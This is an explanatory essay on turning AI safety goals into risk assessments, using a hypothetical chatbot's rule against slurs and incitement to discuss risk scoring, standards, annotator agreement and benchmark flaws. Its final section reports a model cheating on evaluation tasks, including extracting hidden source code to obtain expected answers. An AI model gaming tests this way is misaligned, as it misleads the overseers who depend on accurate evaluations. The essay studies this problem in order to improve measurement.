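# Operationalising AI safety in risk assessment and risk management: why it is difficult and costly

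## What it means to operationalise AI safety

Operationalising AI safety means turning an aim such as "the system must not help people do harm" into definitions, measurements and procedures that an organisation can apply and outsiders can check. Few people dispute the aim, but it is difficult to specify it precisely enough that two people judging the same system separately would reach the same verdict. Someone has to decide what counts as harm, how often it is allowed to happen and over what period, and what evidence is sufficient. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices have worked on such questions for decades, and their methods are known as risk management. Much current work on AI safety tries to apply those methods to AI.

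Suppose a company is about to release a public chatbot built on a large language model, a system that learns patterns from large amounts of text and generates text. One of the company's rules is that the chatbot must not produce slurs or incite violence. Two assessors score the risk of a slur using the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), a guide for public-sector teams. They rate likelihood from 1 (a probability below 5%) to 5 (above 80%) and impact from 1 to 5, then multiply the two ratings. The scale doesn't specify whether the probability is per conversation, per year or per some other unit. The chatbot produces a slur in one conversation out of 10,000 and holds a million conversations a year. The first assessor calculates the probability per conversation, gets 0.01%, and enters a likelihood of 1. The second considers the whole year, finds a slur practically certain, and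 enters 5. If both rate the impact at 3, the same risk scores 3 in one workbook and 15 in the other, out of a maximum of 25.

Both assessors have read the wording correctly, and adding one line ("per year of operation") would resolve their disagreement. Other gaps take more work to close. For harm to people, the UK government describes a "minimal" appetite for risk as accepting a "low chance" of any repercussion and a "cautious" appetite as accepting "little chance" of a significant one, but it gives no figure to distinguish "low" from "little".

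### Risk, and what remains of it

In safety engineering, risk is the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Electropedia's *risk* (2013), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), gives this definition and traces it to ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide to safety in standards. ISO 31000, a general standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines risk more broadly as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, an effect that can be positive, negative or both (ISO, 2018). A late launch of the chatbot or bad press about it is a risk under this broader definition, but not under the narrower one, which counts only harm. The British toolkit uses the broader sense. Its impact table lists staff turnover and media coverage beside costs to citizens, so a high score does not necessarily mean that anyone is in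 danger.

The word "combination" does not specify how to combine likelihood and severity. The simplest rule is to multiply them, which gives the expected harm. At one slur per 10,000 conversations, a million conversations a year would produce 100 slurs. An event 100,000 times as bad as one slur, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, has the same expected harm, but few people would treat the two alike. This is one reason to show likelihood and severity as separate figures.

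Inherent risk is the risk before any safeguards, and residual risk is what remains once they are in place. If a filter catches 90 of the 100 slurs the chatbot produces each year, ten remain, provided the filter works as well with real users as it did in testing. Many AI developers instead consider marginal risk, the risk that a system adds compared with a chosen baseline. If the baseline is a rival's chatbot that also lets through ten slurs a year, the marginal risk is about zero, even though readers still see the ten slurs.

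### The five stages

Standards divide risk management differently, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds five core stages in them: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. The output of each stage is the input to the next.

The company starts planning from what it knows about the chatbot's purpose, its expected users, the laws that apply and the other systems it connects to. Staff use this to write down the scope, the objectives and the criteria for later judging whether a risk is acceptable. The scope should include foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, so the plan should mention both customers who want help with a letter of complaint and those who want a leaflet against their neighbours' religion.

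Once the scope is settled, the next step is to identify risks by searching for ways things can go wrong. The results go into a risk register, which lists each risk's source, the event that could follow, the existing controls and the consequences. In one entry for the chatbot, the source would be a model that learned slurs from web text, the event would be a user coaxing it into writing the leaflet, and the consequence would be people suffering abuse or attack. Older industries have structured methods for this search. In a hazard and operability study, a group goes through a system and applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to its parameters. For the chatbot, "no" might suggest a filter that is out of service and "more" a conversation far longer than anyone has tried. Teams also use red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail. Companies use it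 again later to check their safeguards. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), which compares company frameworks with international standards, repeatedly criticises companies for not making clear which purpose an exercise had.

In risk analysis, the company assigns a level of risk to each entry in the register. The evidence comes from its own tests, outside assessors, usage data and incident reports. Suppose that 3 out of 1,000 hostile prompts lead the model to produce slurs in testing. To estimate the risk, testers still need to know how many users will send such prompts and what happens to the people the output reaches.

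In the evaluation stage, the organisation then compares the estimated risk with the criteria set during planning and decides whether to release the system, reduce the risk first, gather more evidence, or stop. AI developers use "evaluation" differently, to mean testing models, which is part of analysis in risk management. A company that has "evaluated" its chatbot in the developers' sense may never have compared the result with any limit.

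The company then mitigates the risks that fail the comparison. Guide 51 puts inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users, because built-in properties tend to last, while guards can fail and people ignore instructions. For the chatbot, inherently safe design would mean training the model on data that never teaches it to abuse anyone. That option looks weak, since Ziosi and colleagues cite emerging evidence that filtering the training data may keep a model ignorant of complex science and engineering but is less successful with simpler tendencies such as toxicity. So the company depends largely on guardrails, meaning any measures that stop a model from producing or delivering prohibited output, such as a program that checks each answer before the user sees it. A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a model to produce what its guardrails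 should prevent.

The last resort, information for users, can become a way to transfer risk. The British toolkit lists "transference" as one of four ways to treat a risk, and a notice that users rely on the output at their own risk counts as an example. Such a notice shifts responsibility for the slur but does not prevent it. In *Open Problems*, Ziosi and colleagues exclude transfer from mitigation because it does not itself reduce harm.

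After mitigation, the changed chatbot goes through analysis and evaluation again, and the cycle repeats until the residual risk is acceptable or the company gives up the release. *Operationalising AI safety* (Dash, Choudaha and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the work by product stage, from inception through data collection, model training and validation to deployment, and attaches risks and remedies to each stage. That order makes it easier to see who should act when, while the risk-management order is better for checking whether anyone estimated a particular risk and decided what to do about it.

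### The main frameworks and how specific they are

The company can look for instructions in several documents, most of them voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. ISO 31000 sets out a process for managing any kind of risk in any kind of organisation, but prescribes no particular techniques. ISO/IEC Guide 51 has more detail on analysing and reducing risk, but is meant mainly for committees that draft safety standards. Its third edition (ISO/IEC, 2014) put more emphasis on risk reduction. ISO/IEC 23894, from 2023, applies ISO 31000 to AI and lists sources of risk such as poor transparency. ISO/IEC 42001, from the same year, covers how an organisation runs its AI processes as a whole, including risk management. A company that followed all four would probably still have to set its own limit for slurs.

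The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the best-known American counterpart. arc42's *NIST AI RMF*, a summary for software architects, describes it as voluntary guidance that defines a process rather than a fixed set of controls. According to the online edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), a revision is in progress, and the White House has instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Anyone who uses the framework to decide which harms to consider will therefore need to note the edition. NIST also plans more specific guidance in profiles for particular sectors. In April 2026, it announced a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile on the web page for its *AI Risk Management Framework*.

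The safety frameworks that AI developers write for themselves are much more concrete. Ziosi and colleagues compared the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. These companies name the risks in advance, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger specified safeguards. Meta ties its thresholds to three outcomes: stop development, do not release, or release. This concreteness comes with a narrow scope. OpenAI includes a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. A slur in a chat would almost certainly not meet these criteria, so the chatbot company would find little in such a framework about its own rule.

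The companies also seldom define risk, give reasons for a threshold, or explain how a test result translates into likelihood and severity, all of which the standards require. Ziosi and colleagues compared published documents, not practice, so they allow that companies may do some of this internally. They recommend combining the standards' systematic approach with the companies' specific measures. That seems right but incomplete, because someone would still need to supply the numbers for a combined document.

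### Why general-purpose models fit badly

Safety standards begin with a product's intended use. A kettle has one, but a general-purpose model drafts letters, writes code and discusses symptoms, and its developer cannot list all its other uses. *Open Problems* (Ziosi et al.) reports that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, and most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Regulators who sort AI systems by sector or level of risk have the same problem, because one model can fit several categories at once.

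The boundary of the system becomes less clear when other firms reuse it. ISO/IEC 42001 has separate roles for AI producers, providers and users. The chatbot company buys its model from a developer and provides a service to the public. If it also fine-tunes the model (trains it further on its own data), it becomes partly a producer too. Suppose it then licenses the chatbot to a business that moderates online forums. The moderators need a system that can recognise a slur, name it and explain why the post should be removed, so a rule that suited the public product now hinders their work. There is no standard method for listing such dependencies, or for recording which firm is responsible for what at each point where one relies on another.

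A model's abilities also change with the wording of the prompt, the number of attempts and the tools around it. Testers may underestimate what a system can do if they allow fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have. Google tries to account for this by testing its models with the kind of supporting software that later products are likely to include. Even so, if the chatbot company adds web search a month after release, its register and estimates will be out of date.

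Finally, many AI safeguards are recent, and some have no sustained record of use. An engineer who installs a pressure valve can look up how often such valves fail, but the residual risk recorded in the company's file depends on an assumption about the filter that few outsiders could confirm. The older standards are still useful. Repeated assessment and an honest record of what the assessors do not know are, if anything, more necessary for a product that keeps changing.

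### Three kinds of unsolved problem

In *Open Problems*, Ziosi and colleagues review the literature stage by stage and list the questions that remain unresolved. For each question, they name the people best placed to work on it and the kind of difficulty involved. Some questions lack a scientific or technical consensus. Others arise because the practice of AI developers conflicts with established risk management, or because established methods do not suit the technology. The rest concern poor implementation, where experts broadly agree on what to do but organisations do not do it well. The 39 questions are distributed as follows.

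| Stage | No consensus | Misfit with risk management | Poor implementation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Identification | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 (one has no label) |
| Analysis | 5 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| Evaluation | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Mitigation | 2 | 5 | 2 | 9 |

Spending more money would not tell the chatbot company how to keep its tests valid as models improve, because researchers have not agreed on an answer. To draw a boundary around a product that other firms will rebuild, the company has to adapt methods that were made for something else. Accounting for foreseeable misuse requires staff, time and incentives, and the company could start this week. Only eight of the 39 questions depend on scientific agreement that does not yet exist, and five of those fall in analysis, where testers have to show that a result is valid and has meaning outside the laboratory.

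The counts need some caution because Ziosi and colleagues do not claim that the list is exhaustive, and they warn that a short list can mean that a field understands an area too poorly to state its problems. The four questions listed under evaluation therefore do not show that deciding on a release is easy. Some labels are also debatable. The paper lists the question of how to keep risk comparable when developers measure it in different ways, including as marginal risk, under poor implementation, a category for cases in which consensus exists. Yet it also describes developers who compare their models with human performance, with their own previous model or with a competitor's, and who have no common baseline. That looks more like a missing consensus, and if so, better implementation alone will not make two companies' risk estimates comparable.

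## Turning a principle into a definition that can be tested

Two companies that count different things as slurs cannot compare their slur rates, however carefully they count. So the chatbot company, whose rule forbids slurs and incitement to violence, has to define both terms before it tests anything. Social scientists have a similar problem when they study democracy or social class, which they cannot observe directly. Their methods for turning such ideas into numbers are called measurement theory.

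### Four levels between a principle and a number

In *Measurement Validity* (2002), the political scientists Adcock and Collier distinguish four levels. The background concept is the whole range of meanings people attach to a term. The systematised concept is the one meaning a researcher adopts, written as an explicit definition. The instrument is the procedure for applying the definition, and the scores are its results for individual cases. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts this scheme to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. The levels could look like this for the chatbot's rule.

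| Level | Slurs | Incitement |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Words that degrade people for who they are | Speech that moves people to attack others |
| Systematised concept | The output applies a derogatory term for a protected group to somebody | The output urges violence against people because of their group |
| Instrument | Two trained annotators, written guidelines, a rule for settling disagreements | The same, with separate guidelines |
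| Scores | Number of outputs per 1,000 that contain a slur | Number of outputs per 1,000 that incite |

The definition takes the most thought. Wallach and colleagues show how to write one for a related concept, text that demeans social groups. They choose the groups, for instance women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They then search social psychology and linguistics for observable signs of demeaning text, and find patterns such as comparing a group to an animal, an object or a disease. For each pattern, they define an indicator, which is the number of times the pattern occurs in an output. The output's score is the sum of its indicators.

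The patterns in this definition do not cover common slurs, so an output with three slurs and no animal comparisons would score zero. Better annotators would not help, because they would be applying the definition correctly. This is why Wallach and colleagues want to debate the definition separately from the instrument. People from the affected groups can read a list of patterns and object that it leaves out, say, calling disabled people "inspirational". They would find it much harder to spot the same gap in a classifier, a model that scores a text as permitted or prohibited.

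When nobody writes the definition down, a dispute about values can look like a technical one. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that this happened with fairness in algorithms. Researchers compared rival formulas as if they all measured the same thing, when the formulas expressed different ideas of what is fair. People affected by the algorithms who did not read the mathematics had little chance to join the debate. Tests of language models have a similar gap. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotypes, go from a general definition of a stereotype almost directly to the judgements of paid online workers. Those workers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

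### Defining a slur

A slur is a word that insults people for belonging to a group. The simplest rule would ban the chatbot from producing any word on a list of slurs, but this rule soon causes problems with ordinary requests.

If a learner of English asks about a word she overheard, and the chatbot repeats it and explains that it is an insult, the chatbot mentions the slur without using it against anybody. A historian who wants extracts from a 1930s pamphlet needs the exact wording, and so do the forum moderators who license the chatbot. Fiction is harder to classify because a bigoted character in a novel uses the slur against another character, but no real person is the target. If the targeted character has the name and address of the user's neighbour, the exemption for fiction no longer seems reasonable.

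Some groups have reclaimed words that outsiders use against them, so whether such a word is an insult depends on who says it to whom. The chatbot belongs to no group, so the company could forbid it to use reclaimed words in its own voice but allow them when a user wants help with a memoir or a song. The company would then have to rely on what users say about who they are. A total ban has a different drawback. Wallach and colleagues warn that suppressing demeaning text can also suppress the writing advice that members of a group seek about their own lives.

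The meaning of a word also varies between dialects and languages. A term that is an insult in one place may be a greeting in another. One English slur is also the name of a garden tool, and the ordinary Spanish word for black is dated or offensive in English. A list of English slurs won't include slurs in Polish or Tagalog, which the chatbot may write as fluently as English.

A definition that accounts for these cases might read: "The output applies a derogatory term for a protected group to a person or group, either in the chatbot's own voice or in text that the user is likely to present as their own. Explanation, quotation, moderation work and fiction about invented people are exempt." This is much better than the list, but "likely to present as their own" requires guessing what the user will do next.

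Researchers have published more systematic schemes, such as *xList-Hate* (2026), which breaks hate speech into yes-or-no questions. To count as hate speech, a text must have a protected target and convey hostility, contempt or animus towards it. Further questions cover more severe forms such as dehumanisation, threats and incitement. An explanation of a slur would not be hate speech under this scheme, because it conveys no hostility. The company may still forbid the explanation, since its rule is about slurs, but it has to decide that itself whichever checklist it uses.

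*Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) treats slurs and incitement as separate modules that the designer of a definition can include or leave out. In its worked example, based on Dutch law, annotators also record whether the speaker is an artist or politician at work, and a text marked this way can still count as hate speech. The chatbot company could likewise have annotators record "fiction" or "quotation" separately from the verdict, so that it can later change an exemption without paying anyone to read all the outputs again.

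### Defining incitement

Courts and human rights bodies have argued about incitement for decades, so the company might look to them for a definition. One candidate is the Rabat Plan of Action, the result of a series of expert workshops that the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) concluded in Rabat in October 2012. The plan, printed in OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013), proposes six factors for deciding when incitement to hatred is serious enough to be a crime: the context, the speaker, the intent, the content and form, the extent of the speech, and the likelihood of harm. *Threshold test* (2022), a one-page summary, specifies that a statement has to meet all six.

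The American test comes from a 1969 Supreme Court case. Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, invited a television reporter to a rally on an Ohio farm. The crew filmed a speech by Brandenburg and hooded figures, some of them armed. Only the participants and the crew were present. Ohio fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison. The Court reversed the conviction because the Ohio statute punished mere advocacy, according to the opinion reproduced by FindLaw. Under the test, as given in the National Constitution Center's *Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969)*, a state may forbid advocacy of force or lawbreaking only when the speaker aims to bring about "imminent lawless action" and is likely to succeed.

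Both tests require intent and a real prospect that somebody will act soon, but they differ in scope. The Rabat factors apply to hatred on national, racial or religious grounds, and cover incitement to discrimination and hostility as well as violence. Brandenburg covers incitement to any lawless action, whoever the victim is. A leaflet urging people on a street to shun their Muslim neighbours could qualify under Rabat if it met the other factors, but would probably fall outside Brandenburg because shunning people is not in itself illegal.

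A chatbot transcript contains little of what either test needs.

| Rabat factor | What a court needs to know | What the transcript contains |
|---|---|---|
| Content and form | How direct and provocative the text is | The whole text |
| Intent | Whether the speaker meant to incite; recklessness is not enough | The user's requests, but not their plans for the text |
| Speaker | Standing with the audience | Only the user's own claims |
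| Context | Social and political tensions at the time | Whatever the user happens to mention |
| Extent | Size of the audience and its means to act | One reader, and no record of later publication |
| Likelihood | A reasonable probability of action against the group | Almost nothing |

Suppose the chatbot writes the leaflet against the neighbours' religion. The transcript is the same whether the user deletes the text or prints 500 copies the evening before a march past the mosque. The company sees the content but not the audience, so under Brandenburg, too, it would have to guess the purpose and likely effect.

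It is not even clear who the speaker is. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that a user who expresses a message through a language model is still speaking, with the model as a tool, but says it is unsettled whether a model could ever be a speaker. If only people can have the necessary intent, a call to violence that the chatbot produces unasked has no speaker who could be held responsible under either test, even though a reader could still act on it.

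Researchers who study social media have an easier task than those who evaluate AI chats. *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (2020) turned EU criminal law on incitement into a sequence of yes-or-no decisions. The law covers only public incitement, and the researchers could treat that condition as always met because they studied public posts. A chat with an AI system is private until the user shares it, so evaluators can't make the same assumption.

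The company therefore needs a definition that depends on the text alone. For example, it could prohibit output that urges or justifies violence against people because of a protected characteristic, in a form that somebody could publish unchanged. This rule leaves out speaker, extent and likelihood, and considers intent only as far as the wording conveys it. It will forbid a good deal of speech that is legal in the United States, so the company should not describe every violation as illegal. OHCHR distinguishes between criminal speech, speech that may justify a civil suit, and speech that carries no sanction but still raises concerns about tolerance. Much of what the company wants to stop probably belongs in the last group. The rule also needs exemptions like those for slurs, so that the chatbot can still translate a wartime speech for a history student.

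### How much annotators disagree

Annotators then have to apply the definitions, and Wallach and colleagues consider three kinds. Sociolinguists are good at spotting linguistic patterns, members of the affected groups bring experience that others lack, and online workers are probably the cheapest but may need more training. All of them need guidelines with examples and counterexamples, followed by pilot rounds to find ambiguities.

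Testing a definition takes time. In *Towards Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (2023), ten law students labelled posts against legal definitions of hate speech. One of them, a volunteer, spent five hours on fewer than 50 labels, including training and meetings, or over six minutes per label. At that rate, two annotators would need more than 200 hours between them to each label 1,000 outputs, though training would take up a smaller share of the time on a larger set.

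Suppose the chatbot company pays for those hours, and two annotators each flag 50 of the 1,000 outputs as containing a slur. Both flag 30 of the same outputs, each flags another 20 that the other passes, and both pass the remaining 930. They agree on 30 + 930 = 960 outputs, so the raw agreement is 96%.

The figure is flattering, because most of the outputs are plainly harmless and the annotators could hardly disagree about them. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance if each flagged outputs at their usual rate without reading them:

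κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement, here 0.96, and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. Each annotator flags 5% of the outputs. By chance, both would flag 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of them and both would pass 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so Pe = 0.905. Kappa is then (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.055 / 0.095, or about 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If one annotator passed every output without reading it and the other flagged 5%, they would agree on 95% of the outputs, but their kappa would be 0.

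The slur rate the company reports depends on how it counts the 40 disputed outputs. The rate in this sample is 3% if an output counts only when both annotators flag it, and 7% if one flag is enough. With a limit of 5%, the same chatbot would pass under the first rule and fail under the second.

Kappa depends on how common violations are in the sample, so comparing two kappas requires knowing what each sample contained. If each annotator had flagged half of the outputs and they had again agreed on 96%, kappa would be 0.92. A company can therefore report a much higher kappa, with just as many disputed outputs, by including many obvious slurs in its sample.

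Legal training does not remove the disagreement. In *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024), legal experts judged which posts were prosecutable, and differed mainly over whether a post could incite violence. The researchers kept these differences by labelling a post prosecutable if all the experts considered it so, likely prosecutable if two did, unlikely if only one did, and not prosecutable if none did. They hold that experts who disagree on such a subjective task can all be right. A company would still need a cut-off, because a filter has to block an answer or let it through, but these labels would let it see how many outputs depend on where it sets the cut-off.

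Sometimes the annotators lack information. The law students in *Towards Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* found posts with hateful or violent language whose original meaning they could not determine without more context, which hiring more students would not have provided.

A larger panel can average out individual quirks, but not a bias that most of its members share. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that annotators' toxicity ratings in several widely used data sets correlated with features of African American English. Models trained on these data were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if its author self-identified as African American. Annotators who were told a tweet's dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive. If annotators all misread the dialect in the same way, their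 kappa would be high, so the company cannot use agreement alone to show that its labels are right.

Using a language model as the annotator does not solve this either. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which examines language models as judges, distinguishes reliability (how stable the scores are over time) from validity (whether they capture the intended concept). A model that marks the same dialect as offensive every time produces reliable but invalid scores.

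### A short list or a broad definition

Much of the disagreement would disappear if the company went back to its word list. Two people who search for the same 200 words will get the same count, a computer can do the search at almost no cost, and users can know in advance what is forbidden. Broad definitions are also easier to abuse. The Rabat experts warned that the broader a country's definition of incitement, the more easily it can be applied arbitrarily, and they described vague laws that authorities had used against minorities.

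But the list covers very little. The leaflet can call the neighbours vermin and name the night to burn their shop without using a listed word. Suppose 100 outputs in a sample are hateful under the broad definition, and only 20 of them contain a listed slur. Suppose the list also catches 30 harmless quotations and explanations. Two people applying the list would flag the same 50 outputs, giving a kappa of 1, but 30 of those outputs would be harmless and 80 hateful outputs would go unflagged.

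One solution is to break the broad definition into smaller questions, as *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* did with EU law so that annotators could apply it reliably. Two people who disagree about whether a post is hateful may still agree that it is about a religious group and calls for violence.

Smaller questions can still be hard to answer. *Indicators for characterising online hate speech and its automatic detection* (2024), a scheme for Twitter posts, includes the indicator "possible violent response", for posts so violent or intense in tone that they could easily set off hatred and violence. The annotator has to predict how readers will react, which is similar to the likelihood factor in the Rabat test and just as hard to judge from the text. Another indicator, for posts that explicitly and directly incite hatred and violence, is easier to check. The hostility question in *xList-Hate*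 falls between these two in difficulty, since one reader may miss contempt in sarcasm or coded language that another notices.

Using separate questions does at least help the company find where people disagree. It can calculate kappa for each question in a pilot, rewrite the guidelines where agreement is low, and drop any question on which agreement stays low. With a single overall label, it would know only that people disagreed. For the chatbot, it is probably best to keep the list as a repeatable check for slurs, and use the questions to decide which hits are exempt and what the list has missed. This costs more than using the list alone, and the company will have to explain why the two methods give different counts.

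### Replacing ratings with observable indicators

The 1-to-5 ratings in a risk assessment also involve subjective judgement. The two assessors who rated the likelihood of a slur at 1 and at 5 had the same facts. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) proposes basing such ratings on 64 factors that an organisation can document. To rate the likelihood of a bias incident, the assessor checks whether anyone has tested for bias, whether the application is new, how diverse the affected population is and how often incidents have happened before. As a rule of thumb, a rating starts at 1 and rises by one for each factor that applies. For example, if sensitive data could be exposed, a high number of users, very sensitive data and very valuable data together give an impact rating of at least 4.

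*Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022) lists properties of a good risk metric. Two are useful here: the metric's value should not depend on who measures it, and the metric should measure what matters.

The factors are likely to make assessors more consistent. Both assessors of the chatbot would open the same incident log and test report, and a third person could check what they found. But somebody still has to decide how many users are a "high number" and which factors apply. The scale stops at 5, so a fifth factor makes no difference, but splitting one factor into two can raise the rating of a chatbot that has not changed.

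The rating of safeguards is a bigger problem. Murphy and Matthews suggest this formula for the final score:

Risk score = Likelihood × Impact × (1 − Control Effectiveness / 5)

Assessors also rate control effectiveness from 1 to 5, but the 64 factors break down only likelihood and impact. If a slur risk is rated 4 on both, rating the filter 3 gives a score of 6.4, rating it 4 gives 3.2, and rating it 5 gives zero, though no filter on a public chatbot is likely to deserve a 5. The two assessors could agree on every documented factor and still reach very different scores because they rate the filter differently.

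Accurate data can also measure the wrong thing. Jacobs and Wallach describe COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Arrests are easy to count, but they depend on police activity as well as on crime. In another of their examples, the British benefits system added up a claimant's wages over a rolling month. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could lose benefits because they appeared to earn £2,000 a month, even though the system had recorded both payments correctly.

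The chatbot's incident log has similar weaknesses. A company with a visible complaints button and a team of annotators will record more slurs than a company with neither, so its likelihood rating will rise. Companies that define a slur differently would also count different incidents, and so fill in the same factor differently.

Murphy and Matthews think it is neither possible nor desirable to remove subjective judgement completely, and they acknowledge that their framework still needs empirical validation. A first trial would not have to be expensive. Several teams could assess the same systems, with half the teams using the framework's factors and half using an ordinary 1-to-5 scale, and researchers could compare how closely the teams in each half agreed. To find out whether higher scores predict more harm, researchers would have to follow the systems after release.

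## What tests of a model can and cannot establish

Once the chatbot company has a definition that annotators can apply, it can start testing. Suppose its testers send 1,000 hostile prompts and the annotators find no slur in the answers. This result shows only that these prompts, sent by these testers, produced nothing that the annotators counted as a slur. The company needs several further assumptions to conclude anything about real users, including whether the chatbot is safe to release to them. Researchers have measured how badly some of these assumptions can fail.

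### Three kinds of test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Because the tasks stay the same, a company can use them to compare two versions of a chatbot and see which produces fewer slurs. It can extend that finding to other prompts only if the benchmark's tasks are a fair sample of them.

In expert red-teaming, specialists change their approach according to how the model responds. If they elicit a failure even once, they have proved that it is possible and shown how it happens. They cannot tell from this how often users will encounter it, because they searched for failures instead of sampling ordinary conversations. If they find nothing, the model may be robust or they may have missed something.

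A human uplift trial measures how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Researchers assign volunteers at random to work with or without the model, so the two groups should differ only by chance in everything else. If one group does better by more than chance would explain, they can attribute the difference to the model, at least for volunteers and tasks like these. This is the slowest of the three tests, and the only one that directly measures how the model affects people's performance.

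### Whether a benchmark measures the right thing

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". About 12% of the benchmarks took all their tasks from readily available data, and another 27% took some of their tasks from it. Using such data can bias a test in ways that are easy to miss. For instance, examiners choose easy numbers for a mathematics exam that forbids calculators, so a model's score on that exam does not predict how the model handles larger numbers.

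Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without them, a company could announce that a chatbot with five slurs in 1,000 answers is safer than one with eight, although chance alone would often produce that gap. The review's percentages are approximate, because agreement between the two reviewers who read each of 46 papers averaged 0.52 on a variant of kappa. The review covers only conference papers up to 2024, so it provides little evidence about the tests companies run in private.

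Another way to check validity is to compare benchmarks with each other. If two tests measure the same thing, they should rank models in roughly the same order. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of the benchmarks. Knowledge tests mostly agreed with other knowledge tests, and reasoning tests with other reasoning tests. Safety tests that shared a label, such as "bias" or "refusal", often correlated weakly and sometimes negatively, so a model near the top of one list could be near the bottom of another.

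One widely used bias test, BBQ, includes a question about Maria and John, who often go to the gym together. The model is asked who is strong, and the correct answer is that the text doesn't say. A model may answer "John" because it has learned a stereotype or because it reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report with a new commercial model, so an apparent drop in bias may be an improvement in reading comprehension.

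Benchmarks with the same scoring format, such as free answers graded by a language model, tended to resemble each other more than benchmarks on the same subject did. The safety tests could still be well made. Bias may consist of several things that do not vary together, so two good tests of different parts would disagree. But the chatbot company can't treat a good score on somebody else's "toxicity" benchmark as evidence about its own rule.

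### Faulty questions and leaked answers

A test designed to measure the right ability can still contain bad questions. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from open-source software projects. The model reads a description of a fault and writes a fix, which a program then checks with tests the model has not seen. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the ability to complete such tasks unaided was a key component of the company's "Medium" risk level for model autonomy, so errors in the benchmark could affect a safety classification.

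OpenAI had tried to prevent such errors by having three experts independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems before it released the set. It nevertheless stopped reporting scores on the set in February 2026, for reasons given in its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Engineers had re-examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one problem, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name not mentioned in the problem description, so a correct fix that used any other name failed.

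These flaws affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. A model that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so flaws in the test may have accounted for much of the gap between that and a perfect score.

Leaked answers raise the score. The problems and their solutions are public, and developers train models on public code. Every frontier model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for at least some problems. A score on this benchmark therefore contains one error that lowers it and another that raises it, and nobody knows how large either is for a given model. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the page where the research organisation publishes its own results for the benchmark, now carries the label "Flawed".

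OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken (27.4%), while a separate group of engineers found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The best pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken and a model passes 80% of them all, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass, which would explain some of those passes. Leaked answers and lucky guesses could explain others, though OpenAI found fewer signs of leakage than in the older set.

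The chatbot company's test set could have the same faults on a smaller scale. A scoring program that used only the word list would mark correct explanations as failures. If the company publishes its hostile prompts, the next model may be trained on them.

### How to count an attempt that broke the rules

Even when a test's questions are sound, testers have to decide what counts as solving them. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts.

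| Cheating attempts count as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (METR discards them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
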